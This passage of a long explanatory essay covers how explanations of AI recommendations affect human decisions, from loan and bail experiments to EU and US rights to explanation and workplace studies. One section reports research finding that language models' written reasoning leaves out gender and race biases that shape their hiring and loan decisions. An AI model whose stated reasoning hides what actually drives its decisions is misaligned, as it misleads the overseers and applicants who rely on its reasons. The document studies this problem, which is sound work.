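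The choice of biographies made that hard to do. The AI labeled six women and one man as teachers, and it was right about three of the women. Someone who overrode all six of the women's labels because the model used gender would have corrected three errors and made three new ones. Overriding them would have improved accuracy if the AI had been wrong about most of these women, and reduced it if the AI had been right about most. Seeing "she" highlighted gives a reader grounds to doubt the model's answers about women in general, but doesn't show which woman is a professor. The rest of the biography might, but participants' accuracy suggests that they didn't respond to their doubts by reading it more carefully, or that doing so didn't help.

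### Noticing a bias and following it

People don't always resist a bias they can see. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) had 350 people predict whether applicants for small loans would repay on time, with advice from a model biased against women. Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the applicant's university, and the model gave lower scores to people from women's colleges.

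Feature attributions made participants more likely to call the model unfair when they included gender, but not when they showed only the university. In both cases, participants who saw attributions predicted repayment for fewer women than participants who saw none. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations helped participants rationalise the model's predictions. People can read a bar showing that "female" lowers an applicant's score as evidence against the model or as a fact about women borrowers. Women did repay less often in this experiment, because the researchers had assigned genders to real loan records to create that pattern. Following the biased model therefore made participants' predictions more accurate but less fair.

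Readers' prior opinions probably affect how they respond to an explanation that reveals the use of race or gender. According to *Explaining Models* (2019), explanations that show how a prediction changes when one input changes were the best at exposing a disparity caused by that input, but only for readers who already thought that using it was unfair.

Goyal and colleagues also tested disclosing the bias directly. After the first ten applicants, participants learned that the model's acceptance rate for women was about two-thirds of its rate for men, below the four-fifths threshold used as a warning sign in American anti-discrimination guidance. Some also saw which colleges were mostly for women. For the model that relied on universities, disclosures combined with attributions led people to recognise the unfairness and accept more women. Without attributions, the full disclosure changed their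 opinion of the model but did not significantly change their decisions. An attribution that lists a college seems to become useful once the reader knows the college's association with gender. However, part of the effect may be obedience, since the disclosure also included the ratio participants should aim for.

### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Participants in the bail and hiring experiments were shown the explanation, but Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, let many people choose whether to see one. According to Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, 2,512 people recruited online acted as loan officers for a private American lender. Each considered two unemployed borrowers who had asked for real loans of $10,000. The AI estimated one borrower's chance of default at below 10% and the other's at above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and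 fund only the low-risk borrower, or override it and approve both. The lender would act on a randomly selected response.

Some participants earned a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others earned $1.00 only if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the paper. Chan's registration of the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), lists three versions of the explanation. The first described in vague terms how a neural network predicts risk. The second added a feature attribution, based on Shapley values, that covered only financial facts. The third version's attribution also included race and gender.

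When the explanation revealed that race and gender had raised the borrower's predicted risk, the share of participants who treated the two borrowers equally rose by 7.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 40.6%. Those figures imply a rise from about 18% to 26%, so roughly three in four participants still didn't override the prediction. According to Altiorem's summary, changed beliefs about the AI's accuracy did not account for the effect. Participants who overrode the prediction therefore seem to have done so because they considered it unjust rather than inaccurate.

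That can be a good reason to contest a recommendation, but the size of the penalty also matters. If race and gender added three points to a predicted default risk of 92%, the predicted risk would still be very high without them. If they added 60 points, most of the case against the loan would disappear. An explanation that shows only that race counted doesn't distinguish between these situations.

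Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* reports that about 80% of participants given the choice looked at the risk scores, but only about 45% looked at the explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to ask for the scores, and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Participants who haven't seen the penalty for race or gender can follow the AI and collect the bonus without thinking they have discriminated.

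People with money at stake might also skip explanations because they care about the score and find the reasons a waste of time. To test this, Chan varied what participants expected to learn, hinting to some that the AI might use financial factors and to others that it might use demographics. When participants had reason to think about fairness, those whose bonus depended on repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation than those with a fixed bonus. The difference shrank when Chan framed the explanation as purely financial. It also nearly disappeared in a version that replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. If the bonus had merely made people impatient with explanations, it should have had the same effect in all these versions.

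The evidence for wilful ignorance is fairly good, but wilful ignorance explains only a small part of the avoidance. More than half of participants skipped the explanation, and many of them had no financial stake in repayment. Most who skipped it probably had ordinary reasons, like the doctors who did not read explanations of antibiotic advice.

Chan also let other people reduce the decision-makers' bonuses, at a small cost to themselves. They took an average of 13.3% from participants who were paid for repayment and had accepted a biased recommendation. Penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to find out whether the AI used race and gender, a choice that may have eased their consciences.

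The online participants had a dollar at stake, and a bank's staff might behave differently. A loan officer's bonus is much larger, but she also has a compliance department, and her bank must legally give refused applicants reasons even if she would prefer not to read them.

### Information that makes an explanation more useful

Chan's second experiment, registered as *Value of AI Explanations* (2025) with a planned 1,000 participants, removed fairness as a consideration. People guessed whether a past borrower had repaid a loan after an AI had labelled it high-risk. They could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main reason for the label. They then learned from a private note that the borrower's two-year gap in employment had been for an accredited training course, and bid again. The AI treated such gaps as a bad sign because most of those in its training data were due to job loss.

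The note should make the explanation more valuable. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gap is the main reason for half of all high-risk labels, and that 80% of borrowers with the label default, whatever the reason for it. Without the note, a participant should always guess "default", so the explanation doesn't help her. Now suppose a borrower who was in training, and whose label came from the gap, has only a 30% chance of default. With the note but no explanation, the average chance of default is 55%, so she guesses "default" and is right 55% of the time. With both, she can guess "repaid" when the explanation gives the gap as the main reason and "default" when it gives another, and she is right 75% of the time.

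But participants' bids fell by 25.6% after they read the note. Among those who also got a short tutorial on how the note and the explanation fitted together, bids rose by 23.7%. Everyone bid in the same order, so some of the fall may have happened because participants lost interest or felt the note had already explained everything. But Chan assigned the tutorial at random, so the difference between the two groups is good evidence that people had missed the connection.

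Child-protection workers are often in this position. The Douglas County team blamed a high score on old allegations. An explanation could have shown the team whether those allegations had raised the score by much, and so whether its objection mattered. The participants' bids suggest that a team with such knowledge may be less inclined to look at an explanation, because it feels it already understands the case.

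### What auditors can do with many cases

Readers trusted the bail model more and considered the hiring AI fairer when the explanations showed only inputs they thought relevant. A designer can produce such explanations without changing any recommendation, so a list of inputs that omits race and gender is not evidence that a model is fair.

Removing gender from the model doesn't guarantee fairness either. If women reoffend less often than men with the same record, a bail model that ignores gender will overestimate women's risk and keep too many of them in jail. Schoeffer and colleagues cite several real cases in which using race or gender made Black people or women better off. The law students would probably have rejected a model like that as soon as they saw that it used race or gender.

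Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments asked people to judge a whole model from one page or correct it one case at a time. An auditor can do more. In the invented city, she could change only the defendants' race and run the model again, and every answer would change. This test would find nothing wrong with a model that used addresses, so she would also have to compare the results for Black and white defendants, which requires knowing their race. She can find out which group's labels are more often wrong only if she knows what the defendants did after release. The explanation helps her decide where to begin. If it lists addresses or women's colleges as important, she can check who lives in those areas or attended those colleges.

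In a similar but very small test, Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of the law students question the bail model through a tool that could show its rules separately by race and gender. Only one of the six trusted the model. The students saw this breakdown only if they thought to ask for it, but most auditors would ask about race and gender first.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) automates the search for influences on a language model's decisions that its written reasoning may leave out. The method changes details in job, loan and university applications, such as the applicant's name, and looks for effects that the reasoning doesn't mention. In hiring, it found unmentioned gender bias in five of seven models, always in favour of women, and unmentioned bias related to Black-sounding names in five. The effects were between 3% and 5%, too small to notice in a single application. An earlier manual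 search of the same data had found the same race and gender biases, which suggests that the automated method works. The automated method also found a new bias, a preference for applicants who speak Spanish.

In hiring, the only biases Grok 4.1 Fast did not mention concerned race. It was also the most open of the seven models, discussing demographic factors in its reasoning that others left out. A manager who compared only the written reasons might well think it was the most prejudiced, much as the law students distrusted the explanation that included race.

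Auditors can also pass their findings to the people who make individual decisions. In a parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations with information about fairness made decisions fairer on several measures and slightly improved performance. The explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically. Participants seemed to shift towards whatever idea of fairness the explanation contained. There are several competing measures of fairness, so whoever chooses which one to show also influences who gets parole.

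## People contesting decisions made about them

An applicant refused by a credit model can't override the decision. She has to persuade someone at the bank, a regulator or a court that it was wrong. She also can't test the model for bias by changing her details and running it again, as an auditor can. She may know only what the bank has told her about the decision, whereas a doctor given a useless explanation of a model's recommendation can still examine the patient.

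### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract to a customer, called CK in court papers, because an automated credit check had found her unlikely to be able to pay €10 a month. A credit assessment firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had run the check. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic behind its assessment. The firm argued in court that this was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. According to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), the firm then gave her no further information, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had already received enough.

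She had a score and a statement that the firm had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. But the score showed very good credit standing, which couldn't explain why she was refused a €10 phone contract. The firm had apparently described a different calculation from the one behind the refusal.

CK sued again, and an expert appointed by a Vienna court said the firm should disclose the data about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the firm to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required.

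The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers had argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, and in February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. A firm must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must be able to understand how the firm used that data. This duty applies even if the firm's system is complicated.

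The phrase "actually applied" makes faithfulness a legal requirement. CK had received an intelligible explanation, but it seems to have been false.

The Court also held that a firm can't meet its duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, since most people couldn't use either to work out why they had been refused. It suggested that a firm might instead tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. This is sensible, but the expert had wanted the formula so that the score could be checked. With the formula and her own data, CK could have hired someone to recalculate her score, but she has no way to check a clear paragraph about her age and address.

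To address this problem, the Court requires a firm that considers some of the information a trade secret, or whose explanation would reveal other people's data, to give that information to the regulator or court. The regulator or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court found that an Austrian rule generally denying access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was incompatible with the GDPR. So a judge may be able to check an explanation that CK can't, provided that someone brings the case and the judge has expert help.

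CK had won the right to an explanation more than five years before this judgment, which sent her case back to Vienna. Few people would put this much effort into a dispute over a phone contract.

### The right to contest

The Court found the right to an explanation in Article 15 of the GDPR, which covers people's access to their data. It said the main purpose of this right is to help people use their rights under Article 22. Article 22 forbids decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must include suitable safeguards.

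According to the Court, people who can't understand the reasons for a decision can't make full use of these rights. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, Dun & Bradstreet could have said that it had decided nothing and that CK should ask the phone company, which probably didn't know how the score worked.

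Article 22 doesn't specify how a reviewer should reassess a decision. A reviewer who sees the same score with the same plausible reasons may agree with it, as many users did in the experiments on wrong advice. CK would have a better chance if she could give the reviewer a fact the model didn't have, or show that one of its facts was wrong.

### Decisions with a person involved

Article 22 may not apply if a bank employee makes the final decision and does more than approve the score. The EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. Under *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that an organisation based on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI's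 role and the main elements of the decision. These systems, listed in the Act's Annex III, include those that assess creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so AlgoSoc argues that it matters only to people who can't get one under the GDPR. Article 86 doesn't itself entitle anyone to a new decision or a human review.

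Article 86 has formally applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, but as of December 2026 it may not help many people. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), adopted in July, did not change Article 86 but postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum) gives the same two dates. An applicant could argue that Article 86 requires only that her bank's system be listed in Annex III, which it already is. The bank could reply that no such system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amending regulation's explanation for the delay does not mention Article 86, so a court may have to settle this.

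Even after December 2027, a bank could keep an old credit model outside Article 86 for years, because the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them also starts in December 2027, and someone who doesn't know that a model assessed her is unlikely to ask about it.

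### The American rule on reasons

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

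*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* (America's Credit Unions) quotes rules that bar a lender from saying only that an applicant failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required credit score. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that she had lived at her address too briefly.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a decision. It sets no number but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. Like the European Court, the CFPB requires the reasons to be faithful. They must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant can't see how those factors relate to repaying a loan.

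The interpretation allows several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, which aren't necessarily the factors that would have changed the decision. The first reason in her letter can be a factor she could never have improved enough to pass.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it, and the agency must investigate. Neither law requires the lender to reconsider its decision, so an applicant who gets a mistake corrected may have to apply again.

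The CFPB had published two circulars about how these duties apply to algorithms. In 2022 it said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex to explain easily. In 2023 it warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on its sample form when the real reason was something else. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not rely on the guidance or prioritise enforcing it in the meantime.

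The list of withdrawn documents did not include the Act, Regulation B or the official interpretation, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The circulars only explained how the CFPB interpreted those duties. NCLC (2025), an organisation of consumer lawyers, describes how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

A more recent change may matter more to applicants who suspect discrimination. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, an amendment that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discriminatory because of its results. Cooley lists three changes, and the notice of reasons isn't among them. But an applicant who learns that her address counted against her, and that most people at such addresses are Black, can no longer use the effects test to complain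 under Regulation B.

### Finding the smallest change

The European Court's suggestion that firms describe the effect of different data resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand and contest decisions, and learn how to get a better result, without requiring firms to reveal their models. Their method looks for an altered application x′ that solves

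min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, y′ is the output the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the two applications. The squared term penalizes outputs far from y′, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. When λ is small, the program changes almost nothing in the application, so it raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

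Years of employment and euros of debt have different units, so the distance needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues propose

d(x, x′) = Σ |x − x′| / MAD

where the sum runs over all the facts in the application. MAD is the median absolute deviation of each fact. Half of all applicants are within this distance of the median applicant. A change therefore counts as small if applicants commonly differ by that much.

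Take the woman from the first example, who pays €900 a month on her debts and has been in her job for four months. The model puts her risk of default at 65%, and the bank approves people at 50% or less. Suppose that, for applications like hers, the estimate falls by 5 percentage points for every €100 less in monthly payments and by 1.5 points for every extra month in the job. Suppose also that the MAD is €200 for payments and 20 months for time in the job. Three changes would each bring her to exactly 50%:

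| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| €300 less in payments | 300/200 = 1.5 |
| Ten more months in the job | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| €30 less in payments and nine more months | 30/200 + 9/20 = 0.6 |

The program arrives at ten more months by raising λ gradually. If λ is 1/60, the best solution is nine and a third more months, which would bring her only to 51%, so λ has to rise further. The result also depends on how the program measures distance. Adding up the changes tends to produce an explanation with only one or two of them, which is easy to read. If the program squared each change before adding, it would choose the mixture in the last row.

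The result also depends on the bank's other applicants. If most of them had changed jobs at about the same time, the MAD for time in the job might be only five months. Ten more months would then have a distance of 2, and the letter would tell her to reduce her debts, although nothing about her or the model had changed.

### Getting approved or exposing a mistake

Now suppose that €350 of her €900 is for a car loan she has already paid off, which the credit agency never removed from its records. With the correct figure of €550, the model would have estimated her risk at 47.5% and the bank would have approved her. But the bank's letter says that she would have got the loan if she had been in her job for fourteen months. This explanation is faithful to the model, and she might get the loan by waiting ten months, but it gives her no hint that the bank had the wrong data.

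She would probably have noticed the mistake if the program had happened to give the other explanation, that she would have got the loan with payments of €600 instead of €900. A plain list of the data would also have revealed it. An American letter listing "length of employment" and "excessive obligations" might have made her suspicious, but she would still have needed her credit report to find the old loan.

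In the EU, an applicant who wants to contest a bank's refusal should ask for their personal data as well as an explanation. The Court of Justice pointed out that the right to check personal data is separate from the right to understand the logic of the decision, so a bank can't satisfy both with one counterfactual explanation.

The conflict is sharper when the model discriminates. "You would have been approved if you had been a man" is useless as advice but very good grounds for a complaint. Programs designed to give advice leave out such explanations on purpose. For example, *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019) describes a method that searches only for changes a person could make. This suits someone who plans to apply again, but it leaves out the explanation that someone who has suffered discrimination would need to contest the decision.

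Even as advice, a counterfactual may not work. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that it relies on the model staying the same and on the person being able to make the suggested change without affecting anything else. If a loan applicant uses her savings to pay off debts, a model that also counts savings may still refuse her. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals so that one is more likely to be useful, but a bank could still choose several that avoid an embarrassing factor.

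### What experiments have measured

European judges assume that people need to understand a decision to contest it effectively. This is a reasonable principle of fair procedure, and a right can be worth having even if few people use it. But the principle does not establish whether people who receive explanations appeal more often, or whether they appeal the decisions that should be appealed. Most experiments have instead measured how fair people consider the process.

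In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people loan application scenarios that varied in whether they included an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. There was no evidence that human oversight had an effect. People don't seem to regard an explanation as a substitute for an appeal, so a bank that offers only one will probably improve only part of their opinion of the process.

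Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a quick result and a chance to take part. When explaining which process was fairest, they also considered which was most likely to give them a favourable outcome, so the fairness ratings partly reflect participants' hopes of getting the decision they wanted.

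The kind of explanation may matter less than designers expect. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, found that the kind of explanation affected people's sense of justice mainly when they saw several kinds and could compare them. A real applicant gets only one letter, so they can't make that comparison.

Explanations could even discourage justified appeals. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, found that explaining a decision made people see automated decision-making in government as more trustworthy. That is good if the decision was right, but someone who wrongly loses a benefit and gets a convincing reason may conclude that appealing is pointless. None of these experiments followed people through a real appeal, so they can't show how often this happens.

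An agency could test whether explanations help people contest wrong decisions by randomly varying the explanations in its refusal letters and having experts review a sample of the refusals, including ones nobody appealed. A good explanation would increase appeals against wrong refusals more than appeals against right ones. The total number of appeals wouldn't show this difference, just as the overall rate at which doctors and loan officers agree with a model doesn't show whether they follow its right recommendations more often than its wrong ones.

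### Appeals against refused care

The best figures on real appeals come from Medicare Advantage. These private insurance plans cover more than half of the Americans in Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. The plans often require approval before treatment, and some use algorithms to help decide. When they refuse approval, they must send specific reasons and instructions for appealing.

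In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), the health policy research organisation KFF analysed figures that insurers report to the government. In 2023, the plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million prior authorization requests. Patients or their doctors appealed against only 11.7% of these refusals, but the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. In 2024, there were about 4.1 million refusals, and the rates of appeal and reversal were similar.

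So specific reasons and a right to appeal aren't enough to produce many appeals, even when most appeals succeed. The figures don't show why. Some patients may have agreed with the refusal or chosen another treatment, while others may have been too ill to appeal or unaware of how good their chances were. The figures also don't separate decisions that involved AI from those that didn't, so they can't show whether people respond differently to an algorithm.

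They also can't show that four in five refusals are wrong, since people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. A lawsuit filed in 2023 relies on roughly this unsupported inference. It alleges that a tool used by the insurer UnitedHealth to predict how long patients need nursing care has a 90% error rate, based on the share of appealed refusals that were reversed.

A better estimate comes from the inspector general of the US health department, who had reviewers examine a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. They found that 13% of the requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved, or about 130 in every 1,000 refusals. At the 2023 rates, patients or doctors would appeal against 117 of every 1,000 refusals and win about 96 times. Even if every successful appeal corrected one of the 130 mistakes, about 34 would remain. The real number is probably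 much higher, because plans also reverse refusals that were justified at first, for instance when a doctor sends a missing document. This comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different years.

The evidence on automation itself is weaker. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its process. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that automation caused the rise or that the extra refusals were wrong.

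For public benefits, the clearest case is Michigan's unemployment agency, which began using a computer system to accuse people of fraud in 2013. The agency later reviewed 22,427 accusations made without human involvement and found no fraud in 93% of them. That figure is much closer to a true error rate than the reversal rate in Medicare Advantage, because the agency didn't wait for people to appeal. Many of the accused never saw the agency's questions, because it sent them to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, so a better explanation in those accounts would not have reached them.

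## Two workplace experiments with opposite results

An employee who has the final say over a decision can override a model without having to appeal, unlike a patient whose insurer refuses treatment. Two experiments on real business decisions tested whether people override a model more often when they can see its reasons, and got opposite results. Staff at a fashion company overrode a model more when they could follow its arithmetic, and sales were lower as a result. People screening health innovations overrode a model less when its recommendations came with written reasons, and their choices were no better.

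### A stock rule that staff could follow

Tapestry, which owns the handbag brand Coach, employs allocators who decide how many of each product to send to each store. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared two models that advised these allocators. According to Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, half of the decisions came with a recommendation from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The other half came with a recommendation from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and allocators couldn't trace how it produced its recommendations.

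The allocators accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often than the simple rule's, and they got better results with the machine-learning model. DeStefano and colleagues describe the two models as performing about equally well, so they attribute the worse results with the simple rule to the allocators' overrides. Brown reports that these overrides led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and less revenue.

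All three measures get worse when a store receives too little stock. Sending more of everything would have improved them but left more handbags unsold at the end of the season. The measures are good evidence that the overrides reduced sales, but a full account would also include the cost of leftover stock.

### Overconfidence and respected colleagues

To find out why allocators overrode the simpler model, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. The researchers call the first reason overconfident troubleshooting. When the rule gave a surprising number, allocators looked for the cause, made up a story that linked the sales figures to the recommendation, and corrected what they took to be the mistake. They understood the rule but overestimated how well they understood the sales it was meant to predict.

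Suppose the rule weights sales from the last three weeks at 50%, 30% and 20%, starting with the most recent. A store sold ten, six and five handbags in those weeks, so the rule recommends 5 + 1.8 + 1 = 7.8, or eight bags. The allocator remembers that one customer bought four bags as gifts last week, so she replaces the ten with a six, gets 5.8 and sends six bags. But large purchases may be common enough that next week will bring another. If she removes the lucky sales she remembers and forgets the days when rain kept customers away, her corrections will usually be too low. With the machine-learning model, she would see only the number eight and have no sales figures to correct.

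The second reason is that allocators knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model. DeStefano et al. call this social proofing, in which people who are unsure what to do take guidance from others with similar knowledge. An allocator who can't inspect a model can still trust a colleague who has worked on it.

Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment can't separate them. The models differed in how easy they were to understand, what data they used and who had helped build them. The simple rule also ignored promotions and holidays, so an allocator who knew that a sale was about to start had good reason to correct it, and may have overridden it for that reason rather than because she could follow its arithmetic. A cleaner test would have given two groups the same machine-learning recommendations and shown only one group how the model worked.

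The overrides still give reason to doubt that users only need to know what a model leaves out. That knowledge seemed to help the child-protection teams in Colorado, but they only had to decide whether to send an investigator. An allocator who knows that the rule leaves out a holiday also has to estimate how many extra handbags will sell because of it.

### Health innovations screened with GPT-4

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 228 people screen 48 entries to a health innovation competition. The organiser, MIT Solve, connects social entrepreneurs with funding and normally screens out about half of the entries before outside judges score the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 version of the paper, describes the design.

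Seventy-two of the evaluators were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and the other 156 were students or recent graduates. Each person worked in two of three conditions: no recommendation, a GPT-4 recommendation alone, and a GPT-4 recommendation with a written rationale. A timer gave them two and a half minutes per entry. Together they made 3,002 decisions.

GPT-4 assessed each entry on five criteria. MIT Solve's screeners regard three as factual: whether the idea has reached the prototype stage, addresses the competition's question and depends on technology. They regard the other two as matters of judgement: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. For each criterion, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning and then estimated the chance that the entry met it. The researchers treated any estimate below 75% as a fail, which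 produced recommendations to pass 20 entries and reject 28.

The table shows how often evaluators made the same decision as GPT-4:

| GPT-4's recommendation | Evaluators without advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59.3% | 82.2% | 78.9% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 23.7% | 44.0% | 55.5% |

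Rationales made a clear difference only in the last row, where they raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points (p = 0.006). The effect was about the same size when the researchers compared people who had screened the same entry, and it didn't differ clearly between experts and non-experts. However, this result is based on what GPT-4 wrote about only 17 entries.

The 2025 abstract reports that people with AI were 19% more likely to agree with it. This figure matches the rise from 54% agreement without advice to 73% with a bare recommendation, so it measures the effect of having any advice. Adding rationales raised overall agreement only to 75%.

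Lane and colleagues also report that AI had its strongest effect when it advised rejection. This is partly because evaluators disagreed more with the rejections in the first place. Without advice, they rejected 22% of the entries that GPT-4 would have passed, and a recommendation to pass, without reasons, removed almost half of that disagreement. They passed 76% of the entries that GPT-4 would have rejected on a matter of judgement. A recommendation to reject these removed about a quarter of that disagreement without a rationale and about two-fifths with one. So evaluators weren't especially quick to accept this kind of negative advice, and rationales only brought its influence closer to that of positive advice without reasons. This counts against negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good, which is how Lane and colleagues explain the effect according to Okoone's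 *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*.

### What the experts' ratings show

Nobody knows which of the 48 ideas will eventually improve anyone's health, so the researchers compared the evaluators' choices with expert opinion. In the 2024 version, MIT Solve judges rated every entry on four qualities. If evaluators choose well, the entries they pass should have higher ratings than those they reject. The table gives that difference in rating points:

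| Quality | Without advice | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The ratings are good evidence that GPT-4's advice helped people choose better entries, with or without rationales. They only weakly support the 2024 text's claim that people given recommendations alone outperformed those also given rationales. The largest gap between the two groups is about 0.07, and each estimate of the AI's effect has a margin of error of about ±0.11.

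In ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*, Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reported a more worrying result for entries that GPT-4 rejected but experts rated highly. Evaluators overrode the AI's recommendation 80% of the time when it came without a rationale, but only 40% of the time when it came with one. If the figures hold up, rationales halved the rate at which evaluators corrected the AI's mistaken rejections.

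Such a large fall is hard to reconcile with the overall results unless it involved very few entries. Across all 28 rejected entries, the override rate fell by about five points, from 40% to 35%. A 40-point fall on three or four entries, about an eighth of the total, would account for this if the rate on the other entries stayed the same. If the 40-point fall involved more entries, evaluators with rationales must have overridden GPT-4 more often than those without on the weaker entries, and their judgement would have been even worse than Ayoubi's figure suggests.

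Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes the newest version of the paper, which compares participants' decisions with those of an expert panel. The paper finds that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, because people who saw rationales rejected more ideas that the experts would have advanced. Wright calls the participants experienced evaluators, although most were students or recent graduates. Okoone adds that rationales made people less likely to advance ideas that the experts would have rejected.

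Those two changes are consistent with people moving closer to a strict adviser. The researchers had told GPT-4 to reject any entry that didn't clearly meet a criterion, and had set the 75% threshold so that it would reject more than half of the entries. Evaluators passed 68% of entries without advice, 62% with bare recommendations and 57% with rationales. A more lenient GPT-4 would have rejected fewer good ideas and passed more bad ones, so its rationales might have led to a different mix of mistakes.

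GPT-4 is also an old model now. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), language models correctly ranked about 79% of pairs of business projects by success, compared with 60% for the best human. Persuading people to follow advice of that quality could improve their decisions, even if they got no better at spotting its mistakes.

### How the researchers' interpretation changed

In 2024, Lane and colleagues reported a more hopeful result. Evaluators who engaged more closely with GPT-4's factual rejections overrode them more often, especially when they were given a rationale. The researchers concluded that organisations should train people in "AI interaction expertise", the skill of questioning AI advice and using it well.

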